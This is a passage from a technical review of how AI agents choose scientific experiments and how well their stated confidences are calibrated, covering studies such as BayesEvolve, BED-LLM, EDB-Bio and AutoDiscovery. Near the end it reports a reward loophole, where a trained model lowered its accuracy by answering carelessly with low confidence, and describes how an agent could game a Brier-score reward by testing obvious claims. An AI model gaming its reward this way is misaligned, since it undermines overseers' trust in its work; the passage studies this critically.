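Other biologists have used expected information gain without accounting for price. Sverchkov and Craven describe a study of gene regulation in yeast that ranked possible gene deletions by their expected gain. The top four deletions for one part of the network settled 60 interactions that earlier data had left ambiguous. But choosing by entropy doesn't always work best. In tests on two models of human cell signalling, another group got better results by choosing the experiment on which two well-fitting models disagreed most.

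### Learning what is true and finding the best candidate

Many automated laboratories try to optimize a result, which doesn't require knowing why it works. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Che, Thavarajah and colleagues connected a language model to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells. The new recipe cut the cost per gram by 40% relative to the previous best.

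Understanding the chemistry and finding the best recipe can require different experiments. Suppose a recipe fails and two ingredients are equally likely to be the cause. An experiment that identifies which one provides 1 bit of information about the chemistry, but it doesn't help the search for the best recipe if the laboratory already has a much better one without either ingredient. Conversely, if two theories of the chemistry predict the same best recipe, a laboratory can find that recipe and still not know which theory is right.

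An agent searching for the best candidate still has to account for uncertainty, because a candidate may look mediocre only because the agent knows little about it. Earlier search systems mostly showed a language model a list of past results and asked for new candidates. *BayesEvolve* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still uses a language model to help propose candidates, but it handles uncertainty with a separate statistical model that predicts how good each candidate will be and how uncertain that prediction is.

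The statistical model is a *Gaussian process*. It assumes that similar candidates tend to have similar scores, so it predicts the score of an untested candidate from the results of tested ones nearby. For each candidate *h* it gives a mean μ(h) and a standard deviation σ(h), which is small close to tested candidates and grows further away. Low scores are good here, and the system tests the candidate with the highest value of

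−μ(h) + βₜ σ(h), where βₜ = β₀ √(n₀/t)

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, weighted by β. The number of tests so far is *t*, and n₀ is the number of random tests at the start, which was 6. β falls to half its initial value after 24 tests and to about a quarter after 100. Suppose lower scores are better, and one candidate has a predicted score of 2.0 ± 0.1 while another has 2.5 ± 1.0. With a weight of 1, the system tests the second candidate because it might be much better than predicted, but with a weight of 0.25 it tests the first.

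Wu and colleagues tried this on five standard mathematical functions with five variables each. They shifted the functions by a hidden amount and withheld their names so that the language model couldn't recall the answers. Each method had 100 tests to find the lowest point. On a normalised scale where lower is better, BayesEvolve finished at 0.195. The same language model finished at 0.473 when it saw an archive of the best past results and at 0.629 when it saw no results. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process but no language model, finished at 0.229, which is close to BayesEvolve given standard errors of more than 0.04 on both scores. Most of BayesEvolve's advantage over the archive therefore seems to come from the explicit statistical model, and the experiment doesn't show that the language model added anything.

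The uncertainty bonus made very little difference. In a separate set of runs, choosing from an archive scored 0.333, choosing by the predicted mean alone scored 0.177, and adding the shrinking bonus scored 0.174. Wu and colleagues credit most of the gain to the predicted mean. By one measure, the bonus slowed the search. Reaching a target score took 19.9 tests on average with the bonus, compared with 16.3 with the mean alone.

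The predictions ranked new candidates well, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual scores, but their uncertainty was badly calibrated. About 68% of actual scores should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95% within two. Only 43% and 65% did, roughly what one would expect if the errors were twice as large as the model implied. This may do little harm to the search, because a larger β cancels the error if every standard deviation is too small by the same factor. But a laboratory that used the intervals to decide whether to stop searching would be misled.

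BayesEvolve also explored less over time, and its late candidates resembled one another. That is reasonable when the aim is to find one good candidate. An agent meant to learn how the whole system behaves would have to keep testing varied candidates, including ones it predicts will score poorly.

### Language models as experiment designers

A language model can also choose experiments directly, by reading the results so far and proposing the next one. Such choices are hard to judge in a real laboratory, where nobody knows the true model. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore built the ten simulated environments in *BoxingGym* from known scientific models, covering topics such as the spread of a disease, the growth of dugongs and the populations of predators and prey. Since the researchers knew each model, they could estimate the expected information gain of any experiment. They scored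 an agent by its *regret*, the gap between the expected information gain of the experiment it chose and that of the best of 100 random ones.

All the models tested struggled, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o had the lowest regret in choosing experiments and often predicted well too, but the two skills did not always go together. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made good predictions in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments.

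Background knowledge didn't reliably help. The language models often did better after ten experiments if the prompt left out what the numbers stood for. In one environment, where the agent had to locate the source of a signal, a model assumed that the signal faded symmetrically around the origin and did not revise this as results came in. Gandhi and colleagues also let GPT-4o write and fit its own statistical models, but this brought no consistent improvement. The statistical models tended to be too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

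Another approach is to let the language model make suggestions and leave the choice to an explicit calculation. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tested this on the game of Twenty Questions, where a player has to identify an animal, celebrity or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. Their method has four steps:

1. The language model lists a varied set of possible targets, and the program removes any that conflict with earlier answers. It treats the rest as equally likely.
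2. The language model proposes several questions.
3. For each question and each target, the program reads off the probability that the model gives to "yes", and from these it computes the expected information gain.
4. The program asks the question with the largest gain and adds the answer to the history.

One of their examples works like Test B. If the target is a famous person, the answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is very uncertain, but it would be almost as uncertain even if the player knew who the person was. With their illustrative numbers, the expected gain is 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits. For "Is this person European?", it is 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits.

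Choudhury and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the share of games won, averaged over six language models and three kinds of target.

| How the player chose its questions | Games won |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71% |
| Most uncertain answer, even if knowing the target wouldn't settle it | 58% |
| Gain computed from the model's beliefs about the target after each possible answer | 42% |
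| The language model's own pick from the same kind of list | 39% |
| The language model's next question, with no list or calculation | 30% |
| Full calculation, but without removing targets that conflict with earlier answers | 27% |

The language models won far fewer games when they chose the question themselves than when the calculation was used to choose it. The models could therefore propose good questions and judge what the answer would be for each target, but they were poor at combining these judgements into a choice.

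The 42% shows a practical effect of incoherent credences. The two formulas for expected gain always agree when probabilities are coherent. A language model's probabilities are not, so it matters whether the program asks how likely each answer is for a given target or how likely each target is after a given answer. Asking about answers worked better. Choudhury and colleagues explain that the possible answers, "yes" or "no", are much simpler than an open-ended set of targets, and they recommend asking the model for probabilities over whichever is simpler. In science that will usually be the result of a well-defined test, but if an experiment produces thousands of measurements at once, the targets could be simpler.

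The language models in these two studies are old, but later work has kept the separate calculation. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a language model proposes experiments or questions, and a program scores them against an explicit set of weighted hypotheses. In a simulated shopping task, the questions chosen this way were more informative than those of a language model alone, even one that reasoned before asking. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) applies a related method to seven of the BoxingGym environments.

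Training can also teach a language model to choose informative questions. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model during training for asking questions with a high expected information gain. They computed the gain from a separate probability model, so the reward did not depend on the language model's own beliefs. The trained model beat methods that calculate the expected gain at every turn, and it used much less computation. It also did better on categories it had not trained on and on a medical benchmark that tests how well a model questions patients.

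These are mostly games and dialogues, where asking a question takes almost no resources and the answer comes at once. But a test on published biological data supports the same conclusion. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained for calibration extracted about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model.

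### When the beliefs are wrong

Expected information gain is calculated as if the agent's beliefs were correct. Gandhi and colleagues note that it measures an experiment's value assuming the model of the results is true, which it generally isn't. They could rely on the measure in BoxingGym because they had written the environments themselves.

An overconfident agent will skip tests it needs. Suppose the agent in the yeast example had a credence of 0.99 in one explanation when the evidence justified only 0.5. It would calculate that Test A gains 0.025 bits, about a twentieth of the correct figure, and would probably spend its money on something else. The error would then go uncorrected because the agent had judged the test not worth running.

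An agent can also be wrong about the test. Suppose Test A is really a coin flip under both explanations, but the agent still believes the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. It runs the test, moves to a credence of 0.9 in one explanation or the other, and records a gain of 0.53 bits, exactly as predicted. It has learned nothing, but it can't tell this from the fall in entropy. Repeating the test would expose the mistake, because the agent expects two runs to agree 82% of the time and they would agree only half the time.

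The last row of the table shows how much the beliefs matter. When Choudhury and colleagues used the language model's beliefs as they were, the model often suggested targets that earlier answers had ruled out, and it settled on a few targets too early. Both problems got worse as the game went on. The full calculation won 27% of games with those beliefs, slightly fewer than the 30% won by asking the model directly for its next question.

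Adam made a mistake of this kind in a later study, which tested 20 hypotheses about which genes code for certain yeast enzymes. One was that a gene called BCY1 codes for a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. Adam's model of yeast metabolism predicted that 11 substances would affect the growth of a mutant without that enzyme, and all 11 affected the mutant without BCY1. But *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains that BCY1 helps regulate metabolism, which could produce the same pattern of growth. The gene may do both jobs. If regulation does predict the same 11 results, the experiments had almost no expected gain for distinguishing the two explanations. Adam could not calculate this because its model did not include that regulation.

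## How accurate are the confidences that models state about scientific claims?

An agent that chooses experiments by expected information gain needs its credences to be roughly right. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's stated probabilities with the truth, using claims already known to be true or false. Most use three measures, which respond to different kinds of error.

### Three measures

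Suppose five of ten candidate compounds protect yeast. One forecaster gives every compound a 50% chance of working. A second gives 30% to five compounds, of which four work, and 10% to the other five, of which one works. A third uses the same two groups but gives 80% to each compound in the first and 20% to each in the second.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. For the second forecaster it is

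(4 × 0.7² + 0.3² + 0.9² + 4 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.29

*Calibration error* is the average gap between a stated probability and the share of claims given that probability that are true. The second forecaster's gaps are 0.50 in one group and 0.10 in the other, so the calibration error is 0.30.

Matta and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one, with ties counting half. This measure is usually called *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The ten compounds make 25 pairs of one that works and one that doesn't. The second forecaster ranks 16 pairs correctly, ties on eight and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80.

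| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everything | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30% and 10% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |

The second forecaster knows far more than the first but gets a worse Brier score. Splitting the score into three parts shows why:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap, here (0.5² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.13. The resolution is the average squared difference between the share of true claims in each group and the share overall, here 0.3² = 0.09. The uncertainty is the share of true claims times the share of false ones, which is 0.25 for every forecaster. The second forecaster therefore gets 0.13 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.29, and the third, with no calibration term, gets 0.16. Relabelling can remove the calibration term, but it can't raise the resolution.

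### Why it pays to state the actual credence

Suppose an agent has a credence *p* in a claim but states *q*. By its own lights, it should expect a Brier score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*. An agent with a credence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1.

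A scoring rule is *proper* if it gives an agent no such reason to exaggerate or hedge, and not every reasonable-looking score is proper. If the score were the plain difference between probability and outcome, without the square, the same agent would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so it would do best to round every credence to 0 or 1. The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Giving 99.9% to a false claim brings a logarithmic penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty for giving it 50%, whereas the Brier penalty is only four times as large.

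Over many claims, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating probabilities that match how often similar claims are true. Developers can therefore train a model on outcomes alone, without knowing the right probability for any claim.

### Predicting experiments from a description

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify which of their predictions are reliable. The researchers hired experts to write 405 questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025, which is after the models' training data ends. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements and asks for the result. For example, one question describes rats with a damaged Achilles tendon that receive a gel with or without a certain peptide, and asks for the difference between the two groups' tissue scores after eight weeks. The models could not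 search the web.

The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. A separate group of experts, matched to questions in their own fields, answered about 20% correctly. The models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

The experts could tell which results were predictable. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated impossible to predict to about 80% on those they rated very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Sehwag and colleagues report that this held even when the models rated both their confidence and the feasibility as high. The experts' overall accuracy was no higher than 20%, so the 80% must come from a fairly small group of questions. If they got at least 5% of the rest right, that group can have held at most a fifth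 of their answers.

Sehwag and colleagues call the experts well calibrated, but a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so the ratings mainly measure discrimination. Even so, a model that reports very high confidence and is right 20% of the time is seriously overconfident on any sensible interpretation of the scale.

The models were more accurate on questions that the human experts had rated feasible, so the questions contained clues to how predictable the results were. The experts' ratings separated the models' correct answers from their incorrect ones better than the models' own ratings did. Adding relevant background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3% on average but barely changed their confidence. When the models wrote their own background notes first, most became less accurate.

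The newest models in this test were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are now several releases old.

### Judging a claim as evidence comes in

A scientific agent usually has some evidence to go on. Igoe and colleagues, at the company Edison Scientific, built a test called EDB-Bio in which a model sees the results of related experiments and gives the probability that a claim is true. It has 96,000 claims for training and another 6,000 for testing, drawn equally from three kinds of data:

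- **Drugs.** The claim is that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
- **CRISPR screens.** Researchers disable genes in cancer cells to see which ones the cells need. The claim is that a certain line needs a certain gene.
- **Genetic associations.** The claim is that a DNA variant raises or lowers a human trait, such as a cholesterol measurement.

Each claim is labelled true or false based on a real experiment, whose result is withheld from the model. The model is shown up to 16 other results, some closely related to the claim and some irrelevant. In one example, the claim was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. Of the seven results shown, two came from the same drug in other cell lines, and both showed the gene becoming more active. The other five found no significant effect. A model trained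 on this task gave the claim a 20% chance of being true, and in the withheld experiment the gene did become more active.

The table gives the main results, averaged over the three kinds of data. Igoe and colleagues trained the Ibis0 models, starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose weights are public.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everything | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
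| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 resemble the second forecaster in the yeast example. They ranked the claims fairly well, but their probabilities were so far off that they scored slightly worse than a forecaster who said 50% every time. Igoe and colleagues describe them as underconfident, meaning the claims were true more often than the stated probabilities implied.

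Part of the reason may be that the researchers chose the claims so that half were true. In the raw data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and cells need the gene in about 10% of the CRISPR pairs. A model that knows such effects are rare, but not how the researchers selected the claims, would give low probabilities. If the share of true claims goes from 10% to 50%, the odds of each claim rise ninefold, so a reasonable probability of 20% becomes about 69%.

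The results on the three kinds of data fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 had calibration errors of 0.33 on the drug claims and 0.31 on the CRISPR claims, but only 0.08 on the genetic claims, which come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings. It also beat the constant forecast on the genetic claims, with a Brier score of 0.202. However, telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse. Either the models applied the instruction badly, or the rarity of real effects only partly explains their miscalibration.

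Igoe and colleagues got a much larger improvement by fitting a two-parameter adjustment to each model's log-odds on half of the claims and applying it to the other half. The Brier score fell to 0.200 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly worse than the best version of Ibis0 that writes its probability as text. Most of the frontier models' problem was therefore the scale of their probabilities. But the Ibis0 classifier, with the same adjustment, still had the best score, 0.171. Such a correction also needs settled claims from the same field.

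### Training on a scoring rule

Two versions of Ibis0 write a probability *p* and receive a reward of 1 − (p − θ)² during training, where θ is 1 if the experiment supported the claim and 0 if it didn't. This reward is one minus the Brier score. One of these versions does some reasoning before it answers, but this didn't improve the scores. The third version, the classifier, produces a number directly instead of writing text, and its developers trained it on the logarithmic score.

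The classifier's lead is partly due to information it had before it was shown any evidence. On the genetic claims, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 without any results, and showing it all 16 results raised this by only 0.05. Neighbouring DNA variants often carry nearly the same signal, so a model can learn about one from another. Over half of the withheld genetic results had also appeared as evidence in the training data. Removing the affected claims changed the average Brier scores of the Ibis0 models by at most 0.005, so memorised results explain little of the improvement. Even so, a good score on these claims is a poor measure of how well a model weighs evidence.

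The training also transferred poorly to new fields. Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two of three kinds of data (drugs, CRISPR screens and genetic associations) and tested them on the third. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.254 on drugs, 0.234 on CRISPR screens and 0.299 on genetic associations, compared with 0.206, 0.171 and 0.154 for the classifier trained on all three. Only the CRISPR score was better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

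The new classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the full classifier's improvement in the calibration term of the score, but almost none of its improvement in resolution. They had learned what range of probabilities to use, but not how to tell true claims from false ones in an unfamiliar field. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration may have transferred only because half of the claims in every field were true. A laboratory where one hypothesis in ten is true would be a harder test.

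### Are the updates the right size?

A model can have a good Brier score and still respond badly to individual results. Igoe and colleagues therefore showed models the evidence one result at a time and recorded the probability they gave after each. They measured the change in log-odds that each result produced, called its *weight of evidence*, in *decibans* (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change). Multiplying the odds by ten is 10 decibans, and doubling them is about 3.

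If a model's updates are the right size, then when a result makes it double its odds on a claim, the actual odds that such claims are true should also double. Igoe and colleagues tested this by sorting each model's updates into five groups by size. Among cases where the model had started from a similar probability, they compared how often claims were true after a large update and after an update close to zero. Plotting the actual change in log-odds against the model's change should give a line with a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the model overreacts.

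Every model had a slope below 1. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen3 answering at once, 0.41 for the Ibis0 classifier and 0.89 for the version of Ibis0 that writes its answer at once. Only that last model's margin of error included 1. The frontier models fell between 0.13 and 0.89. If a model moves from 50% to 80% after a single result, it multiplies the odds by four. With a slope of 0.41, it should have moved only to about 64%, and with a slope of 0.13, only to about 54%.

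Some of the measured overreaction is noise. Models that write their answers give slightly different numbers each time, which pushes the slope towards 0. The classifier always returns the same number for the same input, so noise can't explain its slope of 0.41. It had the best Brier score, yet its updates were more than twice as large as the outcomes justified. An agent that used the classifier to decide whether to stop after one striking result would often stop too early.

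Overreaction is consistent with the frontier models' low probabilities. A model can start too low, move too far up after one result and too far down after the next, and still be too low on average. Claude Opus 5's updates from all 16 results added up to only 1.4 decibans towards the right answer, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. Qwen3, when it answered at once, moved furthest towards the right answer, by 4.4 decibans, but had the worst Brier score.

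On average, the models raised their confidence after supporting results, lowered it after contrary ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones. They were less good at judging relevance. Biologists ranked the kinds of evidence by how directly they bore on the claim. Even for the version of Ibis0 that agreed with them best, the rank correlations between update size and this ranking were only 0.18 to 0.37. On the drug claims, Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight to genome-wide summaries of a drug's effect relative to measurements of the gene in question. The biologists' ranking could be wrong in places, particularly where all the models disagreed with it in the same way.

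The order of the evidence should not affect the final probability. Igoe and colleagues put one strong supporting result in first, fourth, seventh or tenth place among the same nine others. The Ibis0 classifier gave the claim about 26% higher odds when the strong result came first, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 56%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect, and Claude Opus 5 gave slightly lower odds when the strong result came first. Qwen3 and Ibis0 gave less extra weight to the first position when they reasoned before answering.

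In a second check, the researchers paired a supporting result with an equally strong opposing one. They compared a model's response to the pair with the sum of its responses to each result alone. The two differed by 0.3 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 4.2 for the Ibis0 classifier. This check is less decisive than the one for order because, as with the repeated yeast test, weights of evidence only have to add up when the results' errors are independent.

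### Does calibration help to choose experiments?

Igoe and colleagues also hid the results of 16 experiments and let different methods choose which to reveal. Their own method compares the experiments by expected information gain. For each experiment, a separately trained simulator writes one plausible result that supports the hypothesis being tested and one that doesn't. Ibis0 estimates how likely each result is and how that result would change its confidence in the main claim.

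The first experiment chosen this way provided 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with 0.062 for the best model that picked from the list and 0.023 for a random choice. The factor of 2.5 mentioned earlier is the ratio of the first two figures. It covers only the first experiment, and it measures information by the fall in uncertainty of the Ibis0 classifier, which also chose the experiment. Since that classifier overreacts, some of the fall may be unjustified.

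A better test is how quickly the belief approaches the right answer. On that test, the method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level, but it was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. On the drug data, the best frontier model tied with the method even on the first measure.

Despite its calibration, Ibis0 did no better than the untrained models when the researchers asked it to name the most informative experiment directly. As in the game of Twenty Questions, the benefit came from using the model's beliefs in an explicit calculation.

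### Overconfident and underconfident at once

SciPredict found models far too confident, while EDB-Bio found them underconfident. The two tests used different models, but most of the contrast is more simply explained by what the models were asked to rate. In SciPredict, a model rated its confidence in its own answer, often a number or a sentence with many possible wrong alternatives. In EDB-Bio, it gave the probability that a yes-or-no claim written by someone else was true, with evidence available. The EDB-Bio scale therefore measures belief in a claim rather than the model's trust in its own answer, and a low probability can mean high confidence that the claim is false.

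The second forecaster in the yeast example is underconfident by the standard of EDB-Bio, because it gives the compounds an average chance of 20% and half of them work. Converting its probabilities into answers would give "doesn't work" for all ten compounds, with 70% confidence for five and 90% for the others. Its average confidence would be 80% and it would be right half the time, so the same forecasts would count as overconfident.

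The frontier models' low probabilities in EDB-Bio are therefore not evidence of underconfidence. Raising all of an agent's confidences to correct for underconfidence might make things worse, because it would also raise the agent's confidence in its wrong answers. A laboratory should first find out what each probability refers to.

### Confidence that a run has worked

An agent also needs to judge whether its own work succeeded, separately from whether the hypothesis is true. It may be sure that it ran a growth test correctly and still doubt that the compound protects yeast. But if it is too confident that it ran the test properly, a positive result will make it too confident in the hypothesis. In the first yeast example, a positive test raised the credence from 0.2 to 0.67. If there is only a 70% chance that the agent ran the test properly, and a botched test provides no evidence, the credence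 should be 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.53. An agent that put the chance of a proper test at 95% would arrive at 0.64.

Agents judge their own runs poorly when asked to state their confidence as a number. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) studied agents that use tools to answer questions in several steps. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the agents' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.454 and an AUROC of 0.593. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set across many subjects, the figures were 0.656 and 0.614.

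Their alternative computes 48 quantities from the probabilities that the model gave to each token throughout the run, such as how much the probabilities vary within a step, how they change between steps and how many steps the agent took. A simple statistical model then estimates the chance of success from these quantities. It can learn from a few hundred runs with known outcomes, but the method needs token probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

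On GPQA, this cut the calibration error to 0.102 and raised the AUROC to 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, it cut the calibration error to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only to 0.644. Much of the improvement in calibration on that benchmark could have come from learning that the agent usually fails, which doesn't help identify the runs that succeeded. The figure of 0.031 is also less precise than it looks, because a language model decided which runs had succeeded, and it agreed with human experts in only 90–95% of the cases Zhang and colleagues checked.

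The agent's tools affect its confidence too. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model in three settings: without a tool, with a tool it had not been trained to use, and with the tool after that training. The table gives the model's average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, untrained | Tool, trained |
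|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, web search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA, web search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024, running code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025, running code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500, running code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a search nearly always returns something, which the model mistakes for support, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. However, the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics, so the subject may account for part of the difference. The model had only 3 billion parameters, and even with code it was at least 87% confident in wrong answers. If this explanation is right, many laboratory instruments would be more like a search engine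 than a code interpreter, since a plate reader, for example, returns a number even if the agent has put the wrong sample in it.

Scoring rules can also train an agent to judge its own answers, but they can leave a loophole that EDB-Bio doesn't have: on hard questions, the agent can get almost as much reward by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence in it. One reward that Xuan and colleagues tried was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. An agent that has a chance *p* of being right and says so expects a reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². If it has a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.01, compared with 0 for nonsense.

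With this reward, the small model's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%. A revised reward gave every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, whatever the confidence. With the revised reward, accuracy rose slightly from the original 43% to 46%, but calibration error fell only to 0.303.

Ibis0 could not improve its score by choosing easy claims, because other people had written the claims and real experiments had settled them. An agent that proposes its own hypotheses and is rewarded only for the Brier score of its credences could score almost perfectly by testing claims whose answers are obvious, such as whether yeast survives in boiling acid.

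## Can an agent find its own questions by looking for surprises?

An agent that already has hypotheses can use expected information gain to choose which experiment to run, but not to find hypotheses worth testing. Several groups have tried to get agents to find these by rewarding results that change the agents' beliefs.

### Measuring surprise

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define the *Bayesian surprise* of a result as the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing it:

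surprise = Σ p(h|y) log₂ [p(h|y) / p(h)]

Statisticians call this distance the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the yeast example, a positive result on Test A raised the credence that the compound neutralises the acid from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowered the credence in the other explanation to 0.1. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. A second positive result would raise the credence from 0.9 to 0.99, a surprise of only 0.10 bits. The same result can therefore surprise one observer much more than another if they start with different credences.

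As with Test B, an unpredictable result need not be surprising. Finding exactly 137 colonies on a plate is not surprising if that count is equally improbable under both explanations. Itti and Baldi tested their measure by tracking the eyes of eight people watching television clips and video games. 72% of eye movements went to parts of the screen that were more surprising than average. A shower of randomly coloured pixels scored high on measures of visual change for as long as it lasted, but it soon stopped being surprising.

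### How AutoDiscovery searches

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, applied this idea to scientific data. Their system, developed at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, receives a dataset, a description of it and a budget, but no research question. It tests each hypothesis in five steps:

1. A language model proposes an analysis of the data and a hypothesis about how it will turn out.
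2. The program asks the model *n* times, with some randomness in the output, whether the hypothesis is true.
3. The model writes code for the analysis, runs it, fixes errors and reviews whether the code followed the plan.
4. The program asks the same question *n* more times, now with the results in the prompt.
5. The program compares the two sets of answers and uses the comparison to decide where to look next.

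The comparison uses the Beta distributions that described the share of yeast strains. The program starts from Beta(1,1) and counts every "true" as a success and every "false" as a failure. If the model answers "true" *k* times before the experiment and *m* times after it, its beliefs are

before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + (n − k) + (n − m))

Suppose the program takes ten samples before the experiment and ten after it, and gets eight "true" answers before and one after. The belief goes from Beta(9,3), with a mean of 9/12 = 0.75, to Beta(10,12), with a mean of 10/22 ≈ 0.45. The mean has crossed 0.5, so the program counts a surprise. With three "true" answers after the experiment, the mean would have fallen only to 12/22 ≈ 0.55, and the program would not have counted a surprise.

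The original search gave every surprise a reward of 1, however large the shift was. A change from six "true" answers to four would count as a surprise, because the mean falls from 0.58 to exactly 0.5. So would a change from ten to none, which lowers the mean from 0.92 to 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues replaced this in a February 2026 revision with a reward that grows with the shift, because many hypotheses fell close to the boundary.

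The program arranges its hypotheses in a tree. Below each one are further hypotheses that the model proposed after seeing the results on the path leading to it. To decide which branch to extend, the program gives each branch a score:

score = surprises / tests + C √(2 ln N / tests)

The first term is the share of the branch's tests that were surprising. The second is a bonus for branches with few tests, where *N* is the number of tests in the parent's whole branch and *C* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose *N* is 25, and the first branch has had 10 surprises in 20 tests while the second has had 1 in 4. With *C* = 1, their scores are 1.07 and 1.52, so the program chooses the second branch. With *C* = 0.2, the scores are 0.61 and 0.50, so it chooses the first.

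### What surprised the model, and what surprised people

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, testing 500 hypotheses on each. It found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods with the same model and budget, and it did best on 17 of the 21. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, it only tied with a simpler search without a bonus for neglected branches.

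The researchers also asked people to rate 1,620 hypotheses from four of the datasets. Besides Bayesian surprise, they had tried three rewards based on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The table gives the average human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
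| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two-thirds of the discoveries that surprised the model also surprised the raters. Asking the model directly for surprising hypotheses worked far worse.

Agarwal and colleagues are generous in calling their raters domain experts. They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform, and accepted anyone with a master's degree or doctorate in science, mathematics, computing or engineering who met the language and residence requirements. The median rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. The surprise ratings barely depended on how familiar the raters said they were with the subject.

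The ratings for interest and usefulness were almost the same under all four rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that both qualities are too subjective to guide a search. But the ratings also give no reason to think that surprising hypotheses are more useful than others.

More of the surprises were negative than positive, meaning that the model expected the data to support a hypothesis and they did not. A negative surprise can occur just because the dataset is small. One example analysis uses data from 80 brain donors to identify influences on a cognitive test score, and a real but modest effect could easily go undetected in so few people.

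### How strong is a sampled belief?

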